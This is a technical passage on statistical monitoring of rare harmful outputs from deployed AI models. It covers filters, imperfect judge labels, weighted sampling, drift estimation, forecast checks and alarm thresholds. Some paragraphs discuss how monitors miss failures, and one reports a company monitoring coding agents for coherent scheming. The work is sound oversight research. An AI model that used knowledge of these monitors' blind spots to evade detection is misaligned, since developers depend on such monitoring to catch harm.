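With c = 3, R = 2 and a forecast of two self-harm incidents, the robust estimate after a week with six incidents is 2.6, compared with 3.0 for the standard filter. After a week with 20, W² is 1/19 and the robust estimate is 2.3, compared with 6.4 for the standard filter.

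Giving the high count little weight is right if the count was a mistake, for example because a software update made the judge flag harmless outputs. It is a serious failure if the rate has jumped to 20. After four weeks with 20 incidents each, the standard filter's estimate is 14.2 and the robust filter's is 3.7. A stricter version gives zero weight to any count beyond a fixed threshold. It would reject every later count of 20, so its forecast would stay at two for as long as the higher rate lasted.

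Duran-Martin and colleagues acknowledge that their method isn't robust to outliers in the state. They say that filters that reject outliers treat them as containing no useful information. This may be reasonable for a faulty position sensor but not for safety monitoring. Fisch and colleagues make the same criticism of filters designed only for measurement outliers, which respond to a real jump even less than the Kalman filter does.

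More flexible versions estimate how common outliers are. Jia, Huang and colleagues model the noise as a mixture of a normal and a Student-t distribution in *A Novel Robust Kalman Filter With Non-stationary Heavy-tailed Measurement Noise*. Their filter updates the share of each as data arrive and raises R when a measurement looks like an outlier. In their simulated tracking problem, the share of very noisy measurements went from zero to 1%, then 5%, and back to zero, and the filter was more accurate than the existing robust filters they tested. The simulated state never had outliers, so the result doesn't support using the method when the rate may jump.

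A developer can still use a robust filter for routine reporting if a person reviews every week that the filter heavily discounts. Otherwise, the filter will hide the weeks that most need attention.

### When the variance of harm is infinite

So far every incident has counted equally. A developer may instead want to track total harm, measured in money lost or people affected. Suppose the severity X of an incident has a Pareto distribution, with the smallest recorded harm as the unit:

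P(X > x) = x^(−α) for x ≥ 1

For a tail exponent α of 1.5, the mean severity is α/(α − 1) = 3. The variance is infinite, because

E[X²] = ∫₁^∞ x² · 1.5x^(−2.5) dx = ∫₁^∞ 1.5x^(−0.5) dx

grows without limit. With these values, the worst 1% of incidents cause 22% of all harm.

Total weekly harm, like the clustered count, is a sum over a random number of incidents, so its variance is λE[X²]. Because E[X²] is infinite, this variance is too, and no finite value of R is correct. The expected squared error of a Kalman update, (1 − K)²P⁻ + K²R, is then infinite for every gain except zero. The linear filter with the smallest expected squared error therefore ignores the data, so the guarantee that still held for Poisson counts is no longer useful.

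Real harm has an upper limit, so its variance is finite, but that limit determines the variance. If the worst possible incident is a million times as severe as the smallest, E[X²] is about 3,000. With two incidents a week, total weekly harm has a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 77. At a drift of 20% a week, the Kalman gain settles at 0.015, so the filter effectively averages over more than a year. You could not find the correct R from past data, because the largest of 100 incidents is typically only about 28 times as severe as the smallest possible one.

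Sornette and Ide, in *The Kalman-Lévy filter*, replace the variance with a measure of how much probability lies in the tails. If the forecast error and the measurement noise share the same tail exponent α, greater than one, the gain that minimises this measure is

K = 1 / (1 + s^(α/(α − 1))),

where s is the typical size of the noise relative to that of the forecast error. With s = 2, the gain is 0.20 for α = 2, which matches the Kalman filter, and 0.11 for α = 1.5. For exponents below one, the best choice is to use whichever source has the smaller tail and ignore the other.

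This solution is of limited use for harm totals because it assumes symmetric errors, whereas severe incidents only push the total upward. Sornette and Ide also note that if the two exponents differ, the source with the thinner tail should get all the weight. A forecast with normal errors would then always get all the weight, and again the observed harm would not change the estimate.

### Tracking frequency and severity separately

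Tracking the number of incidents and the severity distribution separately is better than adding up the harms. The number of incidents still has a finite variance, so the developer can track it with any of the earlier filters.

If severities follow a Pareto distribution, their logarithms follow an exponential distribution with rate α, which has a finite variance. A gamma distribution for α can therefore be updated exactly. After k new incidents, the developer adds k to the gamma's shape parameter and the sum of the log severities to its rate parameter. A discount factor lets α drift, as it did for the failure rate.

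Estimating average harm from α is unreliable, however. After 100 incidents, an estimate of 1.5 has a standard error of about 0.15. The mean severity is 2.25 if α is two standard errors higher (1.8) and 6 if it is two lower (1.2). The mean becomes infinite at α = 1, and Sornette and Ide cite studies of business losses after accidents that found exponents of about 1.

Counting incidents above fixed severity thresholds avoids both estimating mean severity and assuming a Pareto distribution. A catastrophic incident adds only one to the count, so the infinite variance is no longer a problem. However, severe incidents are very rare. If a tenth of self-harm incidents reach a moderate level and a tenth of those reach a severe level, the expected weekly counts are 2 for all incidents, 0.2 for moderate or worse and 0.02 for severe. The developer then has to track a failure that happens about once a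 year.

The chain of conditional probabilities from Berry and colleagues works here too. The developer tracks the share of incidents that are at least moderate and the share of those that are severe, then multiplies the incident rate by both shares to get the rate of severe incidents. The severe share remains uncertain, however. If ten incidents in a year are at least moderate and one of them is severe, the 95% interval for that share is 1% to 38% under the Jeffreys prior used earlier.

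Thresholds also suit the available severity data. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) describes the MIT AI Incident Tracker, which rates 1,498 incidents from 0 to 5 on ten types of harm. The ratings rank severity without measuring its amount, so a 4 need not be twice as bad as a 2. A developer cannot estimate a tail exponent from these ratings, and their average has no clear meaning, but the developer can count the incidents rated 4 or higher.

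The closest evidence of heavy-tailed severity comes from news coverage, which is a poor measure of harm. *RiskNet* (2026) grouped about 265,000 news reports into 54,386 AI incidents and found that a few incidents received a very large share of the coverage. Its fitted exponent is 2.53. If this is the exponent of the probability density, as is usual for power-law fits, the tail exponent is 1.53 and the variance is infinite. If it is the exponent of the probability of exceeding a given size, which the paper plots beside the reported value, the variance is finite. No public data appear to show how many of a deployed model's incidents come from the same users.

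OpenAI already sorts alerts by severity when it monitors its own coding agents. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, the company checked tens of millions of internal coding trajectories (records of an agent's steps) over five months. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, many of them from deliberate tests by staff. No real conversation reached the highest level, which covers behaviour such as coherent scheming. If the total was at least ten million independent trajectories, the 95% upper limit for the rate at that level is 0.03 per 100,000 trajectories. This limit assumes the monitor would have detected any such case.

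## Counts made from imperfect labels and uneven samples

The weekly count is the number of outputs that a judge flagged, but the filters described so far treat it as the number of incidents. A judge misses some incidents and flags some harmless outputs. False flags matter more when incidents are rare, because harmless outputs then outnumber incidents by thousands to one. A developer may also label suspicious outputs more often than ordinary ones, and the filter has to account for this uneven sampling.

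### From failure rate to flag rate

Two numbers describe a judge's mistakes. Its sensitivity r is the probability that it flags an incident, and its false-positive rate f is the probability that it flags a harmless output. A random output is an incident with probability θ, so the judge flags it with probability

p = rθ + f(1 − θ).

The number of flags among n outputs is then approximately Poisson with mean np.

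Suppose self-harm content occurs in 4 of every 100,000 outputs, and the judge has a sensitivity of 0.8 and falsely flags one in 10,000 harmless outputs. A weekly sample of 50,000 outputs contains two incidents on average. The judge flags an average of 1.6 of these, along with 5 harmless outputs. A developer who counts all 6.6 flags as incidents would report a rate of about 13 per 100,000, over three times the true rate.

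The same judge does well on a common failure and very badly on the rarest one:

| Failure rate per 100,000 | True flags a week | False flags a week | Share of flags that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 100 | 5 | 5% |
| 4 | 1.6 | 5 | 76% |
| 0.2 | 0.08 | 5 | 98% |

False flags also make trends harder to detect. If the self-harm rate doubles, the expected number of flags rises only from 6.6 to 8.2, while the weekly count varies by about 2.6 by chance. Even developers who know r and f exactly need about five weeks of flags to learn as much about the failure rate as they would from one week of perfect labels.

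*When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem at MagicSchool, a company that makes AI tools for schools. Over six months, the company's judges flagged 140,000 failures in 2.5 million evaluations, and a second model failed to confirm 94% of those flags when it re-examined them. The team then required several runs of a judge to agree on many types of failure, chose a judge model for each type, and narrowed the definitions to clear failures. Before the changes, 24 of 4,002 flags were correct, compared with 43 of 88 afterwards. Changes like these alter both r and f, so a filter should not treat the counts before and after them as one series.

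### The Rogan-Gladen correction

In 1978 Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a correction for the same problem in medical screening. It solves the equation for p and puts the observed share of flags, y/n, in place of p:

θ̂ = (y/n − f) / (r − f)

If the error rates are known, this estimate is right on average. But in a week with three flags, the observed share is 6 per 100,000, below the 10 per 100,000 expected from false flags alone, so the corrected failure rate is −5 per 100,000. At a constant true rate of 4 per 100,000, the judge raises fewer than five flags in 21% of weeks, and the estimate is negative in all of them.

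Analysts often replace negative values with zero, as *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) does. In the self-harm example, this raises the average estimate from 4 to 4.9 per 100,000. *Estimating SARS-CoV-2 Seroprevalence* (2021) found the same upward bias in simulations with low prevalence and a test with a high false-positive rate, and attributed most of it to replacing negative values with zero. When prevalence and the false-positive rate were both 1%, its 95% intervals contained the true value only 90% or 91% of the time. In the self-harm example, the false-positive rate is 2.5 times the failure rate.

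A Kalman filter works better without clipping, because a negative value is still an unbiased measurement. The measurement variance, R, must increase to match the noise in these measurements. With the expected weekly count as the state, R rises from 2 to 6.6/0.8², or 10.3, and the settled gain falls from 0.25 to 0.12. The filter's interval for the expected count then runs from −0.2 to 4.2, so it again includes impossible negative values.

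### Putting the judge's errors into the likelihood

*A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) recommends Bayesian methods over the Rogan-Gladen estimate. In a filter, this means leaving the count alone and changing the likelihood:

P(y | θ) = e^(−np) (np)ʸ / y!, where p = rθ + f(1 − θ)

A grid filter contains only positive rates, so its estimate cannot be negative. With the same self-harm prior as in the earlier grid example, a week with three flags lowers the estimate from 4.3 to 3.8 per 100,000. A week with 12 flags raises it to 5.4, while the Rogan-Gladen estimate for that week alone is 17.5. (The posterior-mode filter loses its guarantee of a single peak with this likelihood, so a grid is the safer choice.)

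The developer has to estimate r and f from outputs that people have labelled. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) describes each error rate with a beta distribution. If the judge flagged one of 10,000 outputs that people had labelled harmless, f has a Beta(2, 10,000) distribution, with a 95% interval from 2.4 to 56 per 100,000. A long-run average of 6.6 flags a week is then compatible with any failure rate from zero to about 13.5 per 100,000.

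More weeks of flags do not narrow that range. Sampling noise averages out over time, but a wrong value of f causes the same error every week. A filter that averaged over the possible values of f separately each week would treat this error as independent noise and become overconfident. The filter should instead keep a separate grid for each plausible value of f, as for an unknown drift variance, and carry each grid's weight from week to week.

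The only way to narrow the range is to label more harmless outputs. People would have to check a million of them to reduce the standard error of f to 1 per 100,000, a quarter of the failure rate. *When Bayes goes bad* (2026) also identifies specificity (1 − f) as the limiting factor at low prevalence. It finds that a Bayesian model of this type gave biased estimates when it adjusted for covariates using weak priors.

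### Recent corrections at low failure rates

Several 2026 papers adapt these ideas to language-model judges, but they differ on whether to model the judge's errors. Prediction-powered inference, which does not model them, takes the judge's average over a large sample and adds the average difference (human label minus judge label) on a smaller one. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) derives conditions under which this approach has a smaller variance than a Rogan-Gladen correction.

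For rare incidents, the plain version can be worse than ignoring the judge. Suppose people label 10,000 random outputs and the judge labels 50,000. Human labels alone give the self-harm rate with a standard error of 6.3 per 100,000. Adding the judge's labels raises the standard error to about 12, because false flags vary more than incidents do. Newer versions avoid this by giving the judge's labels less weight. But even unlimited judge labels would cut the variance by only 19% compared with human labels alone, according to a formula in Shen and colleagues.

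In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) study the related task of testing whether a failure rate is below a fixed limit. They derive how accurate a judge must be for its labels to improve on using human labels alone. If the failure rate is close to the limit and the judge's sensitivity is 0.8, its false-positive rate must be below about half the failure rate. For self-harm content, that means below about 2 per 100,000, which is a fifth of the false-positive rate in the example. Their main simulation used a limit of 25%, and they warn that their normal approximations may not hold when failures are rare.

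The Rogan-Gladen approach has one advantage for a filter, which tracks a failure rate that may change. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) show in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that the approach remains unbiased if the rate changes after people have labelled the calibration set, as long as r and f stay the same. Prediction-powered inference becomes biased when the rate changes in this way. If the self-harm rate doubles from 4 to 8 and the developer keeps the old calibration set, prediction-powered inference gives 7.2 on average. Fresh calibration labels remove this modest error.

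Lee and colleagues also calculate how to divide human labels between incidents and harmless outputs. In the self-harm example, their variance formula implies labeling about 625 harmless outputs for every incident. Their intervals had close to 95% coverage in simulations, but the lowest nonzero rate they tried was 5%, over a thousand times the self-harm rate.

Shen and colleagues estimate the failure rate together with r and f, and restrict r and f to intervals derived from the human labels. On toxic comments and unsafe chatbot replies, this reduced the mean squared error by up to 9%, and by up to 30% when they fitted separate error rates for groups of outputs on which the judge was more or less confident. The gains were largest when human labels were scarce. If the intervals are wrong, they bias the estimated failure rate. At 4 incidents per 100,000, an error in f shifts that estimate 25,000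 times as much as an equal error in r.

### Reading the flagged outputs

Most of these calculations assume that people label a random sample. When incidents are rare, the developer can learn much more by having people read the outputs the judge flagged, only about seven a week in the self-harm example. If the readers are reliable, they remove the false flags, and the number of confirmed incidents is Poisson with mean nrθ, or 1.6. That count contains 80% as much information about the failure rate as perfect labels for all 50,000 outputs, compared with 19% for the unread flags.

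The sensitivity r is still unknown. A constant error in r multiplies every estimate by the same factor, so it creates no false trend and is fairly harmless. But r is hard to measure because the missed incidents are among the outputs nobody reads. At a sensitivity of 0.8, reviewers would find one missed incident in about 125,000 unflagged outputs.

MagicSchool tested its judges on 570 invented cases of obvious failure, and the judges caught every one. Rohlfs and colleagues stress that this result does not estimate sensitivity on real traffic. Some judges were also tested on only 12 cases, and a perfect score on 12 cases is compatible with a sensitivity as low as 73.5%.

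Sensitivity on realistic failures can be far lower. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an agent that takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. An automated check was supposed to stop faulty versions of the agent. It caught two of the nine recurring problems that people found in one batch of test conversations, and none of the 23 defects that people confirmed in a batch of 100 conversations.

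The judge's written notes described many of these defects. In a set of 220 conversations, they mentioned a suspected bug in 125, and 114 of those notes described mistakes with the shopping cart or order confirmation. The judge's scoring form had no category for such mistakes, so 113 of them were recorded under "brand voice". The final check did not use the scores and failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no answer or broke a fixed rule. A stronger judge model would not have helped until the developers connected its findings to the check.

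When a check raises no flags, the Rogan-Gladen estimate is zero or negative, whatever the true rate. Zhang and colleagues conclude that no correction can recover the rate from such data. A filter with the right likelihood does not treat the absence of flags as evidence of safety when the check cannot detect failures. If r and f are both zero, the probability of seeing no flags is one at every failure rate, so the count leaves the filter's distribution unchanged, and the filter's uncertainty grows with each week of drift. A filter that assumes r = 0.8 would instead put steadily more probability on low failure rates, making the agent look safe.

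The study covers one agent, and its conversations were generated to include many of the situations the check handled worst, so the figures do not transfer to other products. Human labels were imperfect too. When two people independently read the same 80 conversations, one found defects in 15 and the other in 9, including 8 that both identified.

### When the judge changes

The expected number of flags depends on θ, r and f only through p. If the self-harm rate doubles, p rises from 13.2 to 16.4 per 100,000. If that rate stays the same but the judge's false-positive rate rises by a third, p rises by the same amount. The weekly counts have the same distribution in both cases, so no filter can distinguish them, however many outputs the judge labels.

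Judge models can change abruptly. At MagicSchool, a vendor's upgrade of one judge lowered the share of answers that passed a factual accuracy test from 97% to 11% in one day. Rohlfs and colleagues report that it took considerable time to confirm that the answers themselves had not got worse.

*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) proposes a way to detect such changes. The developer keeps a fixed set of human-labeled outputs, called anchors, and regularly rescores them with the current judge. The product cannot affect these old outputs, so if their scores shift, the judge has changed. If the main monitor also raises an alarm, the method waits for a set number of outputs before it attributes the alarm to the product.

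Li tested this on streams of 1,200 chatbot replies. In one test, a newer and slightly more lenient model replaced the judge after 300 replies. With 200 anchors and one rescored for every five new replies, the method detected the change in all 60 runs, typically after about 500 replies. With 50 anchors and one rescored for every 20 new replies, it detected the change in only 7% of runs. In a harder test, a stricter prompt for the judge made the replies look worse. With a waiting period of 300 replies, the method correctly identified the judge as the cause in 110 of 120 runs. On a second dataset, made up of text summaries, it missed the change to the more lenient judge in 10 of 60 runs but correctly identified the cause in every run with the stricter prompt.

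Those judges gave graded scores for quality, so a shift could show up in any anchor's score. Detecting a shift in rare flags takes far more anchors. At one false flag per 10,000, a set of 200 harmless anchors would contain 0.02 false flags on average, and doubling f would make no visible difference. To expect even ten false flags, the developer would need 100,000 harmless anchors. Rescoring them takes only computing time, but people have to label them first.

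Fixed anchors also miss changes in the judge's error rates caused by new kinds of output. If a new model writes in a different style or users start asking about a new subject, f can rise even though the judge hasn't changed, and the old anchors include no such outputs. Only fresh human labels on current outputs can separate this from a real rise in failures. The weekly reading of flagged outputs provides these labels for f, since the readers remove the additional false flags, but not for r. If the judge's sensitivity falls from 0.8 to 0.4, the number of confirmed incidents halves and the model appears to have become safer. To detect that, people also have to read some outputs that the judge passed.

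### Sampling suspicious outputs more often

Reviewers find more incidents per label when they sample more heavily where incidents are likely. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Pinterest that does this and has run daily for over a year. It estimates the share of views that go to content violating a given policy. A separate model gives each item a risk score, and the system draws items with probability proportional to their views multiplied by their risk score. A language model labels the sample. The system then divides each item's contribution to the estimate by its probability of selection, so an item that was ten times as likely to be sampled gets a tenth of the weight.

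In three policy areas, the share of violations in the sample was 6.0, 10.8 and 11.4 times as high with this sampling as with sampling by views alone. With 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day, Pinterest can typically detect changes of 5% to 6.5% from one week to the next. A plain count would need roughly 500 to 900 violations a day to be that precise, so violations in these policy areas are much more common than the rarest failures in the running example. Pinterest does not publish the absolute rates.

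A simulation by Dobi and colleagues shows what happens when the sampling goes too far. In a population where 0.5% of items were violations, they drew 10,000 items and raised the risk score to different powers:

| Power of the risk score | Violations in the sample | Width of the 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (score ignored) | 0.5% | 1.9 |
| 1 | 1.9% | 1 |
| 4 | 20% | 2.9 |

At the fourth power, the sample contained the most violations and gave the worst estimate. Its effective sample size was about 1% of the actual size, because a few items with very low selection probabilities dominated the total.

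Incident monitoring has the same problem. Suppose a classifier marks 1% of all outputs as suspicious, and that 1% contains 80% of the self-harm incidents. The rate is then 320 per 100,000 among suspicious outputs and 0.8 among ordinary ones. If people label 25,000 outputs from each group without error, they find about 80 incidents a week instead of 2. The weighted estimate of the overall rate is

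θ̂ = 0.01 · y₁/25,000 + 0.99 · y₂/25,000,

where y₁ and y₂ are the counts in the suspicious and the ordinary group. A suspicious incident adds 0.04 per 100,000 to the estimate, and an ordinary one adds 4. In most weeks there are no ordinary incidents and the estimate is about 3.2. In a week with one, it jumps to 7.2. The estimate's standard error is 1.8 per 100,000, compared with 2.8 for a simple random sample, so finding 40 times as many incidents is worth only 2.4 times as many labels. A filter that treated the 80 incidents as an ordinary Poisson count would assume a relative error of 11% when the real one is 45%.

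The variance is smallest when each group's number of labels is proportional to its share of traffic multiplied by the square root of its failure rate. Here, that means about five-sixths of the labels should go to ordinary outputs, where incidents are rarer. People would then find only 27 incidents a week, but the standard error would fall to 1.5.

In *Pro-Active Inference*, Wu, Nair and colleagues (2026) choose each output to label according to how uncertain a model is about it, and update that model as labels arrive. They also divide by the selection probabilities, and give every remaining output a minimum chance of selection to limit the largest weights. Coverage was close to nominal across eight datasets. But their basic formula sometimes underestimated the variance when there were few labels, so they added a correction that widens the intervals.

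### A separate likelihood for each group

A filter does not need the weighted total. It can give each group its own failure rate and likelihood:

P(y₁, y₂ | θ₁, θ₂) = Poisson(y₁; n₁θ₁) · Poisson(y₂; n₂θ₂)

It tracks θ₁ and θ₂ separately and combines them only for reporting, as θ = 0.01θ₁ + 0.99θ₂. The weights now multiply two smoothed rates instead of single incidents. The ordinary group has an expected count of 0.2, and with a weekly drift of 20% its gain is 0.09, so one incident there raises the overall estimate from 4 to about 4.3. A Kalman filter that uses the weighted total would raise it to 5.1, even with the correct measurement variance. The suspicious group has plenty of incidents, so its filter still responds quickly.

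The same structure can handle an imperfect judge if the mean of each count is changed to nₖ[rₖθₖ + fₖ(1 − θₖ)] for group k. Each group needs its own error rates, because suspicious outputs are often harder to judge. Dobi and colleagues therefore estimate their judge's error rates on outputs from the same sampling scheme. False flags distort the estimate most in the ordinary group. At a rate of one per 10,000, the judge raises 2.5 false flags a week in that group, which together would add 10 per 100,000 to the weighted estimate. If people can read only some of the flagged outputs, they should start with those from the ordinary group.

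The disadvantage of separate filters is that a classifier update moves outputs between the groups, so both rates can jump even though the model has not changed. The weighted estimate is less sensitive to classifier updates because it uses only the current week's selection probabilities. When Dobi and colleagues made their simulated risk scores much less accurate, the weighted estimate stayed unbiased, but its interval became 63% wider. With separate filters, the developer should increase the drift variance of both groups in the week of the update, or run the old classifier alongside the new one until the new groups have enough data.

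## How much any filter can learn, and when to raise an alarm

A better likelihood, a finer grid or a more accurate judge removes a fault in the monitoring but does not add incidents to the sample. The remaining uncertainty depends on how many incidents the developer expects each week and how fast the failure rate drifts. These two numbers also limit how soon the developer can distinguish a real rise from chance and raise an alarm.

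### The best precision a drifting rate allows

Let P be the variance of the log rate after a week's update. Before the next count arrives, drift raises it to P + q. A Poisson count with mean λ measures the log rate with a variance of about 1/λ, so it adds λ to the precision (the reciprocal of the variance). Once the filter has settled, the update brings the variance back to P:

1/P = 1/(P + q) + λ

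Multiplying out gives

P² + qP = q/λ, so P = (√(q² + 4q/λ) − q) / 2.

With the running example's q of 0.04, the limits are as follows:

| Expected weekly count | Standard deviation of the log rate | 95% range, as a factor either way | 95% range per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 | 0.08 | 1.2 | 213 to 294 around 250 |
| 2 | 0.35 | 2.0 | 2.0 to 8.0 around 4 |
| 0.1 | 0.78 | 4.6 | 0.04 to 0.93 around 0.2 |

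The formula assumes the log rate is normally distributed, which is crude in the last row. But no filter will reduce the factor from 4.6 to two.

More weeks of data do not help either, because drift makes old counts obsolete as fast as new ones arrive. *Gradient-based filtering under misspecification* makes the same point for a wide class of filters. If observations come at fixed intervals, the tracking error does not shrink to zero over time, although it can if the number of observations per interval grows without limit.

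A larger weekly sample narrows the range, but only slowly. At low counts P is close to √(q/λ), so halving the width of the range on the log scale takes about 16 times as many outputs. To estimate the rate of the rarest failure as precisely as that of self-harm content, the developer would have to label a million outputs a week instead of 50,000.

### What a week with no incidents rules out

When a sample contains no incidents, the rule of three gives an upper limit on the failure rate. If the failure rate is θ, the probability that n outputs contain no incidents is about e^(−nθ). This falls to 5% when nθ = 3.0, so the 95% upper limit is 3/n. For 50,000 outputs the limit is 6 per 100,000, which is 30 times the rate of the rarest failure and above the rate for self-harm content.

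*Missing data as data* credits the rule to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. Drug regulators use it for side effects that never appeared in a trial, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that it can make an unobserved side effect look more common than it is. The same happens if a developer reports 3/n as an estimate, because 3/n is only the highest rate that the sample has not ruled out.

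The rule also assumes that the judge catches every incident. With a sensitivity of 0.8, the limit rises to 7.5 per 100,000. Ten empty weeks in a row would lower the limit for a perfect judge to 0.6, but only if the rate stayed constant.

### Estimating the drift variance

All these limits depend on q, which the developer has to estimate from the same counts. As with the discount factor, the standard method is to choose the value under which the filter gave past counts the highest probability. The logarithm of the likelihood of q is the sum

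log L(q) = Σₜ log p(yₜ | y₁…yₜ₋₁, q).

This sum is nearly flat when counts are low. The difference between two successive counts has a variance of about 2λ + qλ², where the first term is counting noise and the second is drift. Drift accounts for 71% of that variance for the most common failure, 4% for self-harm content, and 0.2% for the rarest failure.

Slow movements over many weeks contain more information than successive differences do. If the log count is treated as a normal measurement with variance 1/λ, the information about log q in each week is approximately

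I = √a (a + 2) / [2(a + 4)^(3/2)], where a = qλ,

and the standard error of log q after T weeks is 1/√(TI). By this calculation, pinning q down to within a factor of two either way takes about 28 weeks for the most common failure, over four years for self-harm content and 19 years for the rarest failure. No model stays in service that long.

Ecologists have the same difficulty with animal tracks. In *State-space models' dirty little secrets*, Auger-Méthé, Field and colleagues (2016) simulated series of 100 measurements from a simple linear model with normal noise and tried to recover its parameters. In 29.6% of the runs, the error in the estimated states was at least 50% larger than it would have been with the true parameters. The failures were concentrated where measurement noise was large. There, the likelihood was sometimes flat, with some parameters estimated near zero. In their three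 hardest settings, the ratio of drift variance to measurement variance was between 0.01 and 0.25. In the running example, it is 0.08 for self-harm content and 0.004 for the rarest failure.

Supplying the true measurement variance cut the share of bad runs to 5.0%, although some confidence intervals still covered every possible value. A developer who uses a Poisson likelihood has the same advantage because it fixes the measurement variance, unless they add an unknown overdispersion parameter. Auger-Méthé and colleagues also had less trouble with a pure random walk, the model used here, than with their main model, which had a third parameter to estimate.

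Fortunately, the estimated rate does not depend much on q. For self-harm content, the Kalman formulas on the log scale give these results when the true value is 0.04:

| Value of q in the filter | Typical error of the log rate | Error the filter reports | Coverage of its 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.26 | 80% |
| 0.04 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 95% |
| 0.16 | 0.39 | 0.46 | 98% |

Setting q four times too high or too low increases the error by only about 13%. But a q that is too low makes the filter understate its uncertainty, while one that is too high makes it overstate it, so a safety team should err on the high side. The worst estimate is zero, which scarce data often produce. The filter then averages all past weeks equally, and after two years each new count has a weight of only 1%.

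Until enough data accumulate, the estimate of q has to rely on prior knowledge. The changes between OpenAI's successive models suggest that a weekly standard deviation of 0.2 is plausible, and a developer might use a prior that spans 0.05 to 0.5. Pooling categories can also shorten the wait for a usable estimate. If 20 categories, each with an expected count of two, shared one value of q, the wait would fall about 20-fold, from four years to a few months. They probably don't share it exactly, since some of OpenAI's rates varied much more than others. It is safer to give each category its own q, drawn from a common distribution that is estimated from all the categories.

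### Checking a filter against the counts it predicts

Nobody observes the true failure rate, so a developer can test a filter only on the counts it forecasts. The log score (the negative log-likelihood from the OpenAI study) is lower for better forecasts. A Kalman filter forecasts with a continuous curve, so the fair comparison uses the area under that curve between y − ½ and y + ½. For the rarest failure, the settled Kalman filter and the discounted gamma filter score as follows:

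| Incidents in the week | Kalman filter | Discounted gamma filter |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 11.6 | 5.0 |

The Kalman filter is slightly worse in weeks with no incidents, slightly better in weeks with one and far worse in weeks with two. At this rate, a week with two or more incidents happens about once every 2.7 years, so a one-year comparison will probably miss the filter's main fault.

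*Fast Bayesian Estimation of Spatial Count Data Models* (2020) also sets out the Dawid–Sebastiani score, which needs only the forecast's mean μ and variance σ²:

(y − μ)²/σ² + log σ²

This score suits a Kalman filter because it uses only the mean and variance, the two numbers the filter produces. For the same reason, it cannot detect a wrong distribution. The two filters in the table have nearly the same mean and variance, so they get nearly the same score.

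Differences between average scores may also be due to chance. The software described in *Spatio-Temporal Analysis of Epidemic Phenomena Using the R Package surveillance* (2014) scores one-step-ahead forecasts of disease counts and tests the differences between models. In the paper's measles example, the more complex of two models had the better average on every score, but a permutation test gave no clear evidence that it forecast better.

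Interval coverage is easier to explain to colleagues. The developer checks how often the next week's count fell inside the filter's 95% interval. For the rarest failure, the Kalman interval contains no whole number except zero, so every week with an incident is a miss and coverage is about 91%. A year of data is a weak test of coverage, however. A test that rejects any filter with six or more misses in 52 weeks would reject a correct filter 4% of the time, but it would reject a filter whose true coverage is 90% only 42% of the time.

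The probability integral transform (PIT) checks the whole forecast distribution. For a continuous measurement, it is the forecast probability of a value no higher than the observed one, and over many weeks a correct forecast spreads these values evenly between zero and one. Counts produce lumps instead. As Feng, Sadeghpour and Li (2017), in *Randomized Predictive P-values*, point out, ordinary residuals of discrete data likewise cluster along lines and tell an analyst little. The remedy is to spread each lump at random:

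u = P(y − 1) + v [P(y) − P(y − 1)]

Here P(y) is the forecast probability of a count no higher than y, and v is a random number between zero and one. *Latent Gaussian Count Time Series* (2018) uses a version without random numbers and gets the probabilities from a particle filter.

A histogram of u shows the type of error. According to *Comparison of Stochastic Claims Reserving Models in Insurance* (2015), a U shape means the forecasts are too narrow, a hump means they are too wide, and a slope means they are biased. *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* (2022) notes that forecast errors may also be correlated, so the order of the values matters too. If high values of u tend to follow high ones, the filter's gain is too low and its estimate lags behind the rate.

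For a Kalman filter tracking self-harm content, the lowest 6% of the histogram's range would stay empty, because the filter assigns that probability to negative counts. The lowest tenth would hold about 6% of the weeks and the next tenth about 15%. The rest of the histogram would look fairly close to what is expected, although weeks with seven or more incidents would be five times as common as forecast. Those weeks would all fall in the top 0.3% of the scale, and ten bars are too coarse to show the excess. A developer who cares about alarms should therefore list the weeks with u above 0.99 separately.

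### Why a posterior alarm needs simulation

A developer can raise an alarm when the filter's posterior probability that the incident rate exceeds a limit passes some threshold. A threshold of 95% does not mean that 5% of alarms are false, or that a safe model sets one off in 5% of weeks, because the posterior probability is an average over all the rates the filter allows, and the developer checks it again every week.

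Suppose the limit is 8 self-harm incidents per 100,000, or four a week, and an alarm sounds when the rate is more likely than not to be above it. By a rough calculation on the log scale, the alarm sounds in well under 1% of weeks when the expected count is steady at 2 a week, but the same alarm sounds in roughly a quarter of weeks when the count is steady at 3.5, which is also below the limit.

The developer therefore has to set the threshold by simulation, as Ross did for the defect-rate alarm:

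1. Choose a reference case, such as a rate that stays at the highest level the developer regards as normal.
2. Simulate thousands of series of counts at that rate, with the real sample size and the judge's error rates.
3. Run the filter on each series and record the week of the first alarm.
4. Adjust the threshold until the average time to a false alarm, called the average run length, is acceptable.

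The simulation has to match the conditions in which the alarm will be used. *Statistical process monitoring to improve quality assurance of inpatient care* simulated alarm limits for adverse events in hospitals. One hospital that triggered an alarm had grown substantially since the previous year, so its limit was probably too low. A developer who doubles the weekly sample also needs a new threshold. The threshold should also account for the number of categories, because 20 independent alarms with an average run length of 200 weeks each will together produce a false alarm about every ten weeks.

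### The Poisson CUSUM

An alarm can also do without a model of drift. The cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, adds up the excess of each count over a reference value k and never lets the sum fall below zero:

Cₜ = max(0, Cₜ₋₁ + yₜ − k)

It sounds an alarm when C reaches a threshold h. To detect a rise from λ₀ to λ₁, the standard reference value is

k = (λ₁ − λ₀) / log(λ₁/λ₀),

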